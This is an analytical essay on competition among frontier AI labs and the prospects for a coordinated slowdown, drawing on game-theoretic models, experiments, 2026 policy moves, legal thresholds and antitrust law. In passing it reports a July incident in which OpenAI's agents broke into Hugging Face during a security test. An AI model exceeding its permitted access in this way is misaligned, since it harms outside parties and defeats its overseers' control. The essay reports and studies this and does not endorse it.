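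Researchers also disagree about whether a larger catastrophe would deter anyone. *Racing to the Precipice* and the fixed-pool model both give firms some reason to fear disaster, but in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) the size of the danger has no effect on the race. All players share the catastrophe equally, so it doesn't affect a lab's choice between deploying its AI now and waiting. For example, suppose going first is worth 100 and going second 20. A 50 per cent risk of catastrophe either way lowers these values to 50 and 10, and going first is still five times as good. This argument fails if a lab can make the catastrophe less likely by slowing down.

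### What it takes to accept a month's delay

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, allows for that possibility and quantifies it. The model covers the period from when AI can automate machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab uses 5 per cent of its compute for safety research and chooses how to divide the rest between making its AI more capable and serving customers.

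During this period every lab's work adds to the hazard, the monthly rate at which a catastrophe that destroys all the labs could occur. Safety knowledge grows with time and lowers the hazard at every later stage. If a lab takes a month longer, it reaches each stage with more safety knowledge but also spends more time exposed to danger. Gan calls the net fall in total hazard from one more month the value of a month, V. A racing lab accepts the delay only if

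V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where π = Π / (Π + NB).

N is the number of labs, and r is the monthly discount rate, which measures how much a lab prefers to be paid a month sooner. Π is the commercial prize for the lab that comes to lead the market. B is what each lab is worth whether or not it wins, provided there is no catastrophe. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value. κ measures how much a head start helps. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds of beating a rival by e^κ, where e here is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.

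The formula comes from weighing what a lab gains and loses by finishing a month sooner. The lab gains r from earlier payment and κ(N − 1)π/N from a better chance of winning. The industry's hazard rises by only V/N, because the lab is one of N contributing to it. Setting V/N equal to the two gains and multiplying by N gives the right-hand side above, which Gan calls the hurdle. If a common rule slowed all the labs equally, no lab's chance of winning would change, and the hurdle would be just r.

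With r = 0.25 per cent, κ = 0.075 and Π = 3B, π is 0.60 for two labs, 0.50 for three and 0.43 for four. The hurdles and Gan's resulting development times and risks are:

| Labs | Nr | κ(N − 1)π | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two, racing | 0.50% | 4.5% | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 0.75% | 7.5% | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
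| Four, racing | 1.00% | 9.6% | 10.6% | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, common rule | – | – | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The hurdles are percentages of hazard, not of the probability of catastrophe. If the total hazard over the period is H, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H), so a 75 per cent probability corresponds to a hazard of about 1.39.

The row for three racing labs is an assumption. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that three labs would spend half their compute on capability research. The only results are the differences between the rows, and these depend on the scenario's numbers, which are judgements.

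If the chance of catastrophe with three racing labs is instead assumed to be 25 per cent, a common rule would lower it to 3.8 per cent, which is still a large reduction but far fewer percentage points. Gan notes that the median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 per cent for such a catastrophe. The model can't be calibrated to a chance below about 12 per cent, because the labs would then spend more than half their compute on capability research even if speed had no effect on who won the prize.

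The result for four labs looks especially artificial. They use 95 per cent of their compute for capability research and 5 per cent for safety, which leaves none for customers. This can happen because Gan leaves out the revenue that labs earn along the way. A real lab that stopped serving customers would soon have trouble paying for its chips.

Gan's baseline also assumes that the total hazard at a given speed doesn't depend on the number of labs, so adding a fourth lab divides the same hazard among more labs without increasing it. This assumption isolates the effect of rivalry, but it conflicts with the worry that every independent project is another chance to build something disastrous.

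Gan therefore tries assuming instead that each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. With the same inputs, the hurdle is about 7.5 per cent for two labs, 8.3 for three, 8.0 for four and 7.5 for five. It peaks at three because each additional lab makes the prize a smaller part of what the labs have to lose. Each lab's research share can therefore fall as more labs join. The total risk still rises from one lab to five in his calculations, because more labs add to it.

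### One lab's restraint and a common rule

In the three-lab baseline, Gan compares one lab slowing down alone with a rule that binds all three. Each lab would otherwise spend 50 per cent of its compute on capability research.

| Research share of the slower lab, or of all three under a rule | Rivals' share if one lab slows | Chance of catastrophe if one lab slows | Chance of catastrophe under a common rule |
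|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |

One lab acting alone achieves 27 to 30 per cent of the reduction that a common rule would. This is much less than under a common rule, as Gan says, but it is close to what one should expect from a third of the industry. The greater obstacle is that the lab gives up most of its chance of winning the prize. By Gan's formulas, a lab that cuts its share to 0.06 per cent lowers that chance from 33 per cent to about 1 per cent.

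If one lab slows down, its rivals won't necessarily do the same. In Gan's model, their response depends on the size of the prize and the number of labs, N. A small amount of restraint by one lab makes the others slow down if Π/B is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With Π = 3B, a lab's restraint would slow its rival if there are two labs, have no effect on the others if there are three, and make them speed up if there are four. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, by contrast, competitors should slow down when one firm credibly commits to caution.

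More labs also make an agreement more tempting to break. Under a common rule, the value of another month falls to r, or 0.25 per cent. For a lab that acts alone, the hurdle is 20 times as high with two labs, 33 times with three and nearly 43 times with four. A voluntary pledge to slow down wouldn't hold in the model, even if every lab preferred the slower pace. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, leaves these hurdles unchanged because it doesn't limit speed.

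The best common rule may also be unrealistic, because it nearly stops capability research and lengthens the period by more than four years. If a rule could lengthen the period by at most 12 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 47 per cent, which is lower than 75 per cent but still far above 6 per cent.

### Publishing everything, and moving staff

Even without a limit on speed, labs could also stop racing if each immediately published every finding about capabilities. They would all work from one shared frontier, so a lab that did more research would advance its rivals as much as itself and couldn't improve its chance of winning. Its research would also bring its own arrival forward and raise the shared hazard in the same proportion, so it would no longer get the full benefit of speed while counting only part of the danger. Gan's hurdle then falls to r, as it does under a common rule.

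Labs in the model go too fast because speed helps them win the prize and because each lab counts only its share of the hazard. Publication works so well because it removes both reasons. If only the link between speed and winning were removed, the chance of catastrophe would be 12 per cent. If instead each lab counted all the hazard from its own research but still competed for the prize, it would be 33 per cent. With both changes it is 6 per cent.

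Gan points out that real publication would fall short of this, because labs could publish late, keep some research private, or worry that foreign rivals would use their findings. The model also leaves out the main way publication could speed AI up, which is by letting labs avoid duplicated work. In the model, labs that share everything advance no faster than one lab would alone with the same share of its compute. Avoiding duplication made progress about three times as fast in the earlier example of ten labs that share different work. Publication might still slow labs down if they feared a catastrophe enough, but labs that didn't would probably speed up.

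Researchers who change employers might have some of the same effect as publication, because telling a new employer about a method shortens the old employer's head start. This is an inference, since Gan's model does not include employees. In the model's baseline, a one-year lead multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 2.5, and a six-month lead by about 1.6. Labs that expect to lose their lead quickly have less reason to hurry. If staff movement made head starts half as decisive, Gan's figures for three labs would change from 18 months and a 75 per cent risk to 29 months and a 49 per cent risk. Nobody has measured how much staff movement shortens head starts.

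But a recruit usually brings a finding to just one firm, which has paid to get ahead of the rest, whereas publication shares it with everyone, so hiring is part of the race. Hiring can also add a competitor, as when Meta recruited researchers and moved back towards the frontier. In Gan's baseline, going from three leading labs to four raises the hurdle from 8.3 to 10.6 per cent, which would offset some of the benefit of shorter leads.

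Staff movement could even produce the worst combination, making labs more equal while still letting each pull ahead with its next secret. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a race is most dangerous when the two best teams are close. Equality does no harm under complete publication, because no lab can pull ahead. So moves between leading labs probably reduce the pressure to race only if know-how spreads so fast that a secret gives almost no advantage.

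### Experiments with people and language models

The models assume that competitors calculate their best response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a race. Participants played in pairs and repeatedly chose between Safe and Unsafe development. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5, and Unsafe also paid more in each round. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last.

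The player who was ahead at the end won a prize of 100 but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The risk of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For instance, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum had a 30 per cent risk. Losers kept their earnings from the rounds.

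Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but they found no difference between the 60 and 90 per cent groups. A separate test of how willing people were to take risks didn't predict their choices either.

They then looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 people. The clearest was that players copied unsafe choices. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it. Players who were behind also seemed to take more risks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers hadn't planned to test it.

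The experiment supports the idea that rivals' behaviour affects how much risk people take. It can't show the effect of adding another competitor, because every race had two players. A setback in the experiment hurt only the player who suffered it, whereas the catastrophe in the formal models hurts everyone. The participants also weren't running companies with boards, investors and safety teams.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, ran the same game with LLMs and extended it to races with up to five players. In the first five rounds of two-player races, OpenAI's small model GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 17 per cent of the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 33 per cent, and three Gemini models between 73 and 83 per cent. People averaged 56 per cent, with far more variety among them than any single model showed.

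In the larger races, Pham and colleagues tested two small OpenAI models in 180 races with 6,120 decisions.

| Model | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16.2% Unsafe | 26.8% Unsafe | 21.9% Unsafe |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 83.7% Unsafe | 87.0% Unsafe | 84.0% Unsafe |

Unsafe choices rose slightly with a fourth player and fell again with a fifth. Pham and colleagues warn against attributing these changes to competition, since adding players also changed the payoffs and lengthened the prompts. If everyone chose Safe, each player earned about 0.33 points a round with three players but lost 0.2 with five. The experiment also had no matching two-player races for comparison.

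The models may not have understood the game, either. In a separate check, an older and smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, stated the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it updated the state of the race correctly only 22 per cent of the time and got the expected payoff right only 17 per cent. Describing a company's executive in the prompt as willing to take risks raised Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model, which is much more than any difference between group sizes. For now, the models' choices are evidence of how they respond to prompts rather than of how AI companies would respond to another rival.

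### How well the models fit researcher dispersal

Adding a lab means something different in each formal model. Gan gives each new lab as much compute as the others have, so the industry's total compute grows with the number of labs. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues hold that total fixed and divide it among more firms. Neither assumption describes dispersal, which divides existing researchers among firms but leaves existing compute undivided.

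Anthropic's split from OpenAI partly fits both versions, because it divided one group of researchers but also brought in extra compute. Meta's campaign is closer to Gan's version, because it added a competitor with its own compute. A merger of leading labs would fit the fixed-pool version best, because it would at first leave the industry's total resources unchanged. Most new labs, including AMI Labs and Thinking Machines, fit neither version, because N counts only leading labs.

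In Gan's model, progress depends on compute and on how much AI speeds up research, so the model can't directly show what a leading lab loses when people leave, but a rough estimate of that loss can be added. In the earlier example, a lab that lost a tenth of its researchers kept 95 per cent of its pace. If that slowdown lasted through Gan's 18-month period, the lab would finish about 2.5 weeks late, and its chance of winning against two equal rivals would fall from 33.3 to 32.4 per cent. That drop is tiny compared with the effect of a new leading lab. The estimate leaves out exceptional researchers, and it may overstate the loss of ordinary ones, since AI would already be doing much of the research by then.

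The model in *Racing to the Precipice* is more sensitive to such moves by researchers, because a team's capability can include its staff's know-how, and the gap between the top two teams determines how safe the winner is. If the top two labs are nearly level, even a few people could determine which one leads. But the model lets a lab turn any improvement in know-how into speed without more chips, so it probably overstates how much researchers can help a lab that is short of compute.

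There may also already be enough leading labs that, in Gan's baseline, another would not speed up the race. In that model, four labs spend everything they can on research, and a fifth changes neither the development time nor the risk. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were all at or near the frontier, not counting xAI or the Chinese developers. But if each lab adds its own hazard, every further leading lab makes a catastrophe more likely, even if it doesn't make the others develop faster.

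## The 2026 calls for a joint slowdown and the firms outside them

In the models of AI races, a rule that binds every leading lab reduces the danger far more than one lab's restraint does. There were three moves towards such a rule in 2026: a letter from AI companies' employees in July, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive in September, and an accord between the White House and six companies later that month. By December, none had limited how fast anyone may develop AI. Few new labs took part, though their absence matters only if they can get near the frontier.

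### The employees' letter

On 28 July employees of several AI developers published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that automated AI research might speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that competition kept every company and country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier AI development, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The newsletter writer thezvi writes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that this distinction won signatures from people who thought it was too early to slow down.

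The letter commits nobody to anything, but OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it as companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that OpenAI helped shape its wording, and Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories.

When akrolsmir (2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) copied the list that evening, 1,134 people had signed, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. That leaves 18 from all other employers. thezvi quotes a rough estimate that the signatories made up 9.8 per cent of Anthropic's staff, 3.3 per cent of OpenAI's and 1.9 per cent of Google's AI staff. The headcounts come from LinkedIn and include sales and other non-research staff, so the share among senior researchers was probably higher.

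At least six of the 18 worked at Thinking Machines, among them its chief scientist, John Schulman. The chief executive and chief scientist of Inherent, another young lab, also signed, as did one anonymous employee each from humans& and Imbue. Willison noted that by early August the letter had 1,324 signatories, including Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. thezvi pointed out that xAI was absent, and no signatory from AMI Labs is known. Discovery Loop did not exist until a week after the letter came out. Nobody has published a list of the people the organisers approached, so a missing firm's staff may have declined to sign or never been asked.

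Schulman said the letter helped establish "common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. He meant that researchers at each lab now know that researchers at the others share their worry, and know that the others know it. He also wanted labs to start designing mechanisms before the government got involved.

### Amodei's essay and the replies

In September, Amodei (2026) called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* so that work on preventing harm could keep up with AI's capabilities. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* gives his two reasons: early signs that AI was improving itself, and a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a security test. In 2023, when models were too weak to act on their own, Amodei had seen little point in a slowdown. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI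 brakes* reports that he now thought an extra year or two before AI reached "critical levels" could reduce the risk substantially.

Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes Amodei's three steps. First, each lab would give independent evaluators the same access to its systems that employees have. Leading labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where necessary. Finally, democratic countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, which he expected to be much harder. Amodei wrote in a personal capacity, as Gibson (2026) notes in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*, but he committed Anthropic to giving evaluators this access. Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI, but nobody committed to a limit on progress.

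Other executives broadly agreed with Amodei but differed on what should follow. Demis Hassabis linked the essay to his own proposal for an industry-wide standards body, which would test models before release and could eventually coordinate a slowdown. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, backed independent auditors but insisted that "a handful of entities" must not end up controlling AI. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding capabilities is a much weaker restraint than slowing research, since a lab that keeps developing in private can still pull ahead.

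Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down together. ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reports that he pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model. On this view, a joint agreement adds little if each lab holds back whatever isn't ready. But a lab that delays a model alone loses ground to its rivals. The employees wrote their letter because of that problem, and Meta's own chief scientist signed it.

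Donald Trump refused a slowdown because of China, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. China's state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve an American monopoly. The third step needs both governments' help, and both had reacted badly within days.

Critics of the industry doubted that labs could restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. In a shorter piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that bank supervisors, to whom Amodei compared the evaluators, work only because the government can punish the banks. An evaluator without that backing can report that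 a lab is going too fast but can't make it stop.

The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic later hired the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator, for $1 billion over five years. The contract pays for a lot of checking, but it also gives Accenture a reason to please its client. Amodei had written that regulation would work best because it would also apply to companies unwilling to cooperate. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) sets out principles for legislation and lists what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

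### The White House Accord

On 29 September Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee responsible for the subject. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. On the same day he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

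The accord provides for outside auditors, which is part of what Amodei asked for, but it sets no limit on progress. The lack of a limit probably explains why Zuckerberg and Musk could sign it alongside Amodei, and why Trump could support it.

No new lab signed, and there is no public sign that the White House asked any to. The five developers that signed were the best-known American companies at or near the frontier, which fits the idea that restraint requires only the leading labs. Nvidia's signature is more surprising because its main role in AI is supplying chips. Microsoft and Amazon, which rent computing power to several leading labs, did not sign, nor did any Chinese developer.

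### Why numbers matter to an agreement

Economists have long studied how the number of firms affects cooperation, mostly in cartels. In the standard repeated pricing game, N identical firms keep their prices high and split a total profit of 1 each period. A firm that cuts its price slightly takes the whole profit for one period. The others then cut theirs too, and no firm earns a profit again.

Let δ be the weight that a firm gives to next period's profit relative to this period's. Cooperating is worth (1/N)/(1 − δ) and cheating is worth 1, so cooperation can hold if

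δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

With more firms, each has a smaller share to lose, but the reward for cheating stays the same. For restraint to hold among three firms, each must give future payoffs a weight of at least 0.67 relative to present ones. With ten firms, the minimum is 0.90.

The formula assumes that rivals notice cheating after one period. If they take k periods, the cheater keeps the whole profit for that long, and the condition becomes δ ≥ (1 − 1/N)^(1/k).

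| Firms | Weight needed if rivals notice after one period | If they notice after three |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

Three firms that take three periods to notice cheating find it nearly as hard to cooperate as ten firms that notice immediately. So good monitoring can make up for having more parties, up to a point.

Experiments suggest people find it harder still. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, had participants in groups of two to five play firms that repeatedly chose how much to produce. Pairs sometimes managed to hold output down and share the higher profit. Groups of three produced about as much as the theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, and groups of four or five were at least that competitive.

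But those participants could not talk to each other. In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion* (Fonseca and Normann 2012), letting participants in a pricing experiment communicate raised profits at every group size, with the largest gains in medium-sized groups. AI executives can talk, and did so publicly in September 2026. The results for groups that could not communicate are therefore probably too pessimistic about four or five leading labs, unless the law keeps the labs from discussing what they would need to agree on.

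AI also differs from pricing in one way that makes joint restraint harder and another that makes it easier. A lab that expects the winner to lead for good has no reason to fear later retaliation, so its δ is effectively close to zero. But an AI disaster could destroy the cheater too, whereas a price war only costs firms money.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, builds on the danger of disaster. In a prisoner's dilemma each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Suppose that winning the race is worth W, losing it costs W, disaster costs D, and the winner's AI causes a disaster with probability p. If the rival pauses, a lab that builds anyway can expect (1 − p)W − pD. That is less than it gets by pausing too, which is zero, once

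p > W / (W + D).

If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this happens at 10 per cent. Above that level the race becomes what game theorists call a stag hunt, in which each side wants to pause if the other will, and the difficulty is being sure that the other will.

The number of labs matters here too. If D = 9W and p = 20 per cent, the same payoffs imply that a lab should pause when it is at least 44 per cent sure that its opponent will. Now treat all its rivals as one opponent, which pauses only if every one of them does. If each rival is independently 90 per cent likely to comply, the chance that all comply is 81 per cent with two rivals but 39 per cent with nine, so the lab pauses in the first case but not in the second. The figures are made up, but they show how an agreement that every lab wants can fail when the compliance of a few is in doubt. This problem is separate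 from the temptation to cheat, which in Gan's model of AI races grows with the number of labs.

These calculations count only labs that could win the race or bring about the disaster.

### Pacing between two firms

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government. In their model, each firm can choose a development speed at any moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety knowledge advances at a fixed speed g, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more capable firm stays at or below the level that safety knowledge can handle. Above that level, the firms face a continuing risk of a disaster that ends both their profits, and the risk doesn't fall as the more capable firm moves further ahead of safety knowledge.

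A firm's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's does. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. They have two simple options. They can both race for ever, or they can both pace, which means advancing only as fast as safety does. Starting from the edge of safety, pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together if

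λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β),

where λ is the effective hazard, the constant disaster rate that would make racing worth what it is really worth.

Suppose that shared progress at full speed makes profits grow by 20 per cent a year, and that safety advances at half the firms' full speed. The right-hand side is then 0.5 × 0.20, so the firms gain from pacing if racing has a disaster rate of at least 10 per cent a year. If safety advanced at 80 per cent of full speed, a rate of 4 per cent would be enough, because the firms would give up less by waiting. Even a firm that wants to move fast therefore has a reason to support safety research.

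Firms won't necessarily reach an outcome just because it is better for them jointly. Fudenberg and Koh find that when the hazard is low, racing is the only stable result within the class of strategies they mainly study. When the hazard is high, pacing is stable and racing isn't. In between, both are stable, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. In that middle range, a nonbinding public letter could affect what labs do if it changed what they expect of each other. Schulman's remark about common knowledge makes most sense in this range.

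In the strategy that supports pacing, the leader races to a certain distance beyond safety and then waits, while a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up. In the model, the follower adds no danger while catching up, because only the most capable AI creates risk. This suggests that an agreement could leave new labs alone until they get close to the leader. But the model assumes that the leader and follower are equally safe at the same level of capability, and a follower might be less careful.

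Pacing also requires each firm to see what the other is doing. Fudenberg and Koh add a delay, so that a capability becomes visible, profitable and risky only some time after a firm has developed it. A longer delay lets a cheating firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond. This increases the gain from breaking the agreement and makes pacing harder to sustain.

Leading labs already work with such a delay. The American Conservative notes that the model behind the Hugging Face break-in was unreleased. If labs followed Musk's suggestion and kept new capabilities from the public while research continued, the delay would grow, and each lab would know less about how far ahead its rivals were. The incident also shows that a hidden AI model can do harm before anyone deploys it, a risk the theoretical model leaves out. Evaluators with employee-level access would help with both problems,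 but only if they could report what they had seen to rival labs or to a body those labs trust.

The model has two firms, so it can't show how a third would change the result. It also assumes the firms can't influence progress in safety.

### Who falls under the legal thresholds

Supporters of a joint slowdown can argue that 30 or 40 new labs needn't prevent one, because only a few firms hold enough compute to advance the frontier. An agreement may therefore need only those firms and the suppliers of their chips and cloud computing. Existing laws are a useful test of this argument, because legislators have already had to decide which developers are big enough to regulate. These laws require safety work and openness but don't limit the speed of AI development.

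California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to developers that, together with their affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Smaller frontier developers must still publish basic information about their models and report serious incidents. New York's amended RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses much the same tests. The European Union's AI Act has no revenue test and presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

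| Rule | Training compute | Revenue | Which new labs it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE, main duties | Above 10^26 | Above $500 million | Probably none |
| SB 53, lighter duties | Above 10^26 | No test | Any that trains at that scale |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | Above 10^25 | No test | Those near Thinking Machines' scale, once they offer a model in the EU |

Among the new labs that have released a model, Thinking Machines comes closest to the European and Californian thresholds for training compute. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters in use times the number of tokens (words or word fragments) in the training text. Thinking Machines' model, Inkling, uses 41 billion parameters at a time, so it would have reached the European threshold with about 41 trillion tokens and the Californian one with about 410 trillion. Developers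 of other recent open-weight models have reported using roughly 15 to 40 trillion, so Inkling was probably near the European threshold and far below the Californian one.

AMI Labs is far below both thresholds. LeCun and his co-authors trained LeWorldModel on one chip in a few hours, which takes at most a few ten-millionths of the compute in the European threshold. Discovery Loop's many small experiments might also stay below every threshold, because the laws count the compute used for a single model, not a company's total.

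Safe Superintelligence is the hardest case for a revenue test. It has raised $8 billion, which would pay for a training run well above 10^26 calculations. But Singh quotes the company as saying on its website that it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". Until it has that product it may have almost no revenue, so it could build a frontier model without facing the main duties in California or New York. The EU's Act also exempts most research done before a developer puts a model on the market. These laws are therefore most likely to miss the companies most committed to research over sales.

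Illinois's SB 315 is a third state measure of this kind, and Amodei said in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that Anthropic supports all three. SB 315 would miss the same labs if it defines large developers as California does. Legislators may still widen the definitions, since lead sponsors of three state laws called the summer's incidents a warning shot in the New York State Assembly's *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (2026).

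A compute threshold can also miss leading labs' own models. Epoch AI's compute estimate for GPT-5, for example, is below California's threshold. OpenAI would still count as a frontier developer if any of its other models had crossed the threshold. But a fixed threshold becomes less useful as developers learn to do more with less compute.

The reply holds up reasonably well for now. The main duties in California and New York apply to roughly the same developers that signed the White House Accord. The pricing game requires a weight on the future of 0.80 if five labs are enough, which would rise to 0.98 if 40 new labs had to join them.

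### A treaty that also covers research

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that considers superhuman AI likely to cause human extinction, published a draft treaty that would go much further. It would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about three times the compute OpenAI used for GPT-3 and a tenth of the European threshold. Countries would also have to register and monitor any group of chips more powerful than about 16 of Nvidia's H100s.

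At that level every serious new lab would fall under the agreement. Thinking Machines could not have trained Inkling. AMI Labs could still train small models, but inspectors would have to watch any sizeable computing cluster it used.

MIRI's draft would also ban research that makes powerful AI possible with less compute. Without such a ban, more efficient methods would gradually make any compute limit useless, and the limit would give people a reason to look for them. The ban matters most if Byrnes is right that a small group could reach superhuman AI with very little compute. It would apply directly to Discovery Loop, since training models with less compute is an obvious task for its system.

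The spread of researchers across many firms makes a research ban far harder to enforce than a limit on training. Inspectors can find a data centre by its electricity use, but a few people with a small computer can develop a promising idea. A government could at least question the managements of five labs, but if the researchers work at 40 companies and many universities, it has to decide what counts as forbidden research and then look for it almost everywhere. The draft therefore deals with outsiders most completely, but it would also intrude the most on ordinary science.

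### Chip and cloud suppliers

The parties to an agreement could track outside firms less intrusively through their suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train frontier models, Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines TSMC needs. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out much of the world's AI computing power. If these companies reported very large orders, the parties would know early which outsiders might catch up.

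Thinking Machines announced its plan for a gigawatt of Nvidia chips most of a year before it expected to start using them. A cloud supplier can also limit how much computing power a newcomer uses, as Google could with Discovery Loop.

Limiting chip supply works better against newcomers than against labs that are already large. Meta, Google and xAI own data centres full of chips, so a supplier can slow their growth but can't take away the chips they have. Google also designs its own chips. Chinese developers can get less advanced chips from domestic suppliers. An agreement would therefore need the leading labs' consent as well as the suppliers' help, and China would need to cooperate or stay well behind.

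The suppliers also have little reason to volunteer. Nvidia earns more when more firms compete, and it has invested in most of the best-funded new labs. Amazon and Google own shares in Anthropic, so new labs could reasonably suspect that a limit served those investments. If a few large labs and their suppliers decided who could catch up, that would be close to the control by a handful of entities that Nadella warned against. A government could partly answer this objection by requiring the reporting and applying the same rule to every customer.

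### Competition law

Competition law exists to prevent rivals from agreeing to hold back a product. American law forbids contracts that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts treat a plain agreement among competitors to limit output as illegal without asking whether it had benefits. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the July letter, mentioned antitrust as one of the difficulties of a coordinated slowdown, according to thezvi.

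Two old antitrust cases suggest how American law might treat a joint slowdown. In 1969 American carmakers settled a government lawsuit that accused them of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces pollution. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a professional association of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The engineers argued that competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the court held that the law doesn't allow the defense that competition itself is harmful. Labs that agreed to slow down because racing is unsafe would be making nearly the same argument.

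In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they had agreed with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. AI labs that agreed to slow down would be holding back a technology that might endanger the public rather than protect it, but the case shows that companies can break the law by agreeing on the pace of technical development, even if they don't fix prices.

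Amodei wanted the government to grant antitrust waivers. Altman answered that labs could begin without waiting for an exemption, The Indian Express reports. They may both be right, because they had different steps in mind. Common safety tests and independent evaluators don't stop anyone from developing a better model, and courts usually judge shared standards by their effects. A shared ceiling on capabilities or training compute would stop labs from competing, so it would need much stronger legal protection. American companies may also jointly petition the government for a rule, even one that limits competition, so the July letter, which asks the government to act, is legally safe.

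Agreement is easiest among three or four labs that dominate the market, but competition authorities worry most about agreements among such firms. If chip suppliers jointly refused to sell to a newcomer, the legal risk would probably be greater, since courts can treat that as a boycott. The American Conservative's objection that pacing would create a cartel therefore has some merit. Its claim that regulation would strangle new companies doesn't fit existing state laws well, because they spare firms with little revenue. But the more an agreement spares new companies, the more it depends on them staying behind the leading labs.

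### Staff who sign and staff who leave

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that help AI companies cooperate. It helps if companies trust each other, gain a lot if all cooperate, and lose a lot if none do. It also helps if they lose little when they cooperate and a rival doesn't, and gain little by exploiting a rival that does. Researchers who move between labs strengthen some of these conditions and weaken others.

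Researchers' moves between firms probably build trust. Schulman had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic before he signed the July letter for Thinking Machines, and Shengjia Zhao had left OpenAI for Meta a year before he signed. People who have worked together can better judge whether a promise from the other's lab is sincere. They may also hear about hidden work sooner, which shortens the delay that makes pacing difficult in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

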